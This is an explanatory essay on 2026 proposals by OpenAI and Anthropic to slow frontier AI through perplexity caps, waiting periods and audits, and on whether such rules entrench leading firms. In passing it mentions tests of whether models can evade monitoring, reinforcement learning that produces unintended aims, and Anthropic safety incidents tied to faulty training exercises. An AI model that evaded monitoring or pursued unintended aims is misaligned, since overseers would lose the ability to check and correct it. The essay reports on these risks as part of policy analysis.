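On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers could pass these limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first test would be whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την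 υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

OpenAI prefers to measure models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea four days later but objected that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. He compared pretraining loss, which is perplexity on another scale, with Anthropic's score for overall ability.

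| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thought developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push them toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of its recent safety incidents.

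In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much a cap could slow progress. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behaved the same way, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap. The delay would be shorter if developers put more effort into reinforcement learning to compensate, as Kaplan expects.

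Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code, so the auditors would fill an important gap.

Sharing such figures also has a drawback. They show competitors where OpenAI stands, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In the race model, this kind of knowledge makes a disaster more likely. But the model doesn't include agreements between developers, and they can't enforce a common limit without knowing who has reached it.

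Amodei made his own proposals on the same day as Altman and Brockman. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, he wants a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. He also wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If a generation of models normally takes six months, a 90-day wait would stretch it to nine months at most, since researchers could keep working with the older model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows the run's original date, and that the company itself decides which work is exempt from the wait as safety research.

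### Would a slowdown protect today's leaders?

Critics suspect that companies call for a slowdown to keep their lead. Whether a slowdown would have that effect depends on the rule. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another when a year-long limit begins. If the limit caps ability at a level the leader has already reached, the follower catches up after six months. If it bans all large training runs, both developers stop where they are and the leader keeps selling the better model. An equal waiting period for every new model would leave the gap roughly the same.

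The leading company could stay ahead under OpenAI's proposal, even though the proposal looks like a ceiling that should help followers catch up. After reaching a perplexity limit, the leader could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and its larger safety staff might help it pass the tests for the next level first. A limit on what companies may release, but not on what they may train, would protect the leaders most, because they could keep using stronger models in private.

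The companies' motives are hard to judge from their gains. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. A rule's effect on a company's profits also doesn't show whether the rule would lower existential risk. Anyone who opposes a slowdown because it would entrench the leading companies has even more reason to oppose a single licensed developer, since the law would then forbid other companies to catch up.

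### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Developers could also reduce their number voluntarily. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project that was close to building AGI. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In the race model, with µ and e both set to 1 and nobody knowing any team's skill, going from three teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 50%.

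The promise to step aside was still in OpenAI's charter on 24 June 2026, but the company's newer statements leave it out. Euronews (2026) noticed in April that the company's new principles didn't mention it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to give up its own project. The company's November proposal favors an industry in which "many companies can succeed", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

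Even if OpenAI still intends to keep the promise, the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It also names nobody else to judge whether a rival is safe enough to deserve help, so OpenAI could go on competing with every rival without openly breaking the promise.
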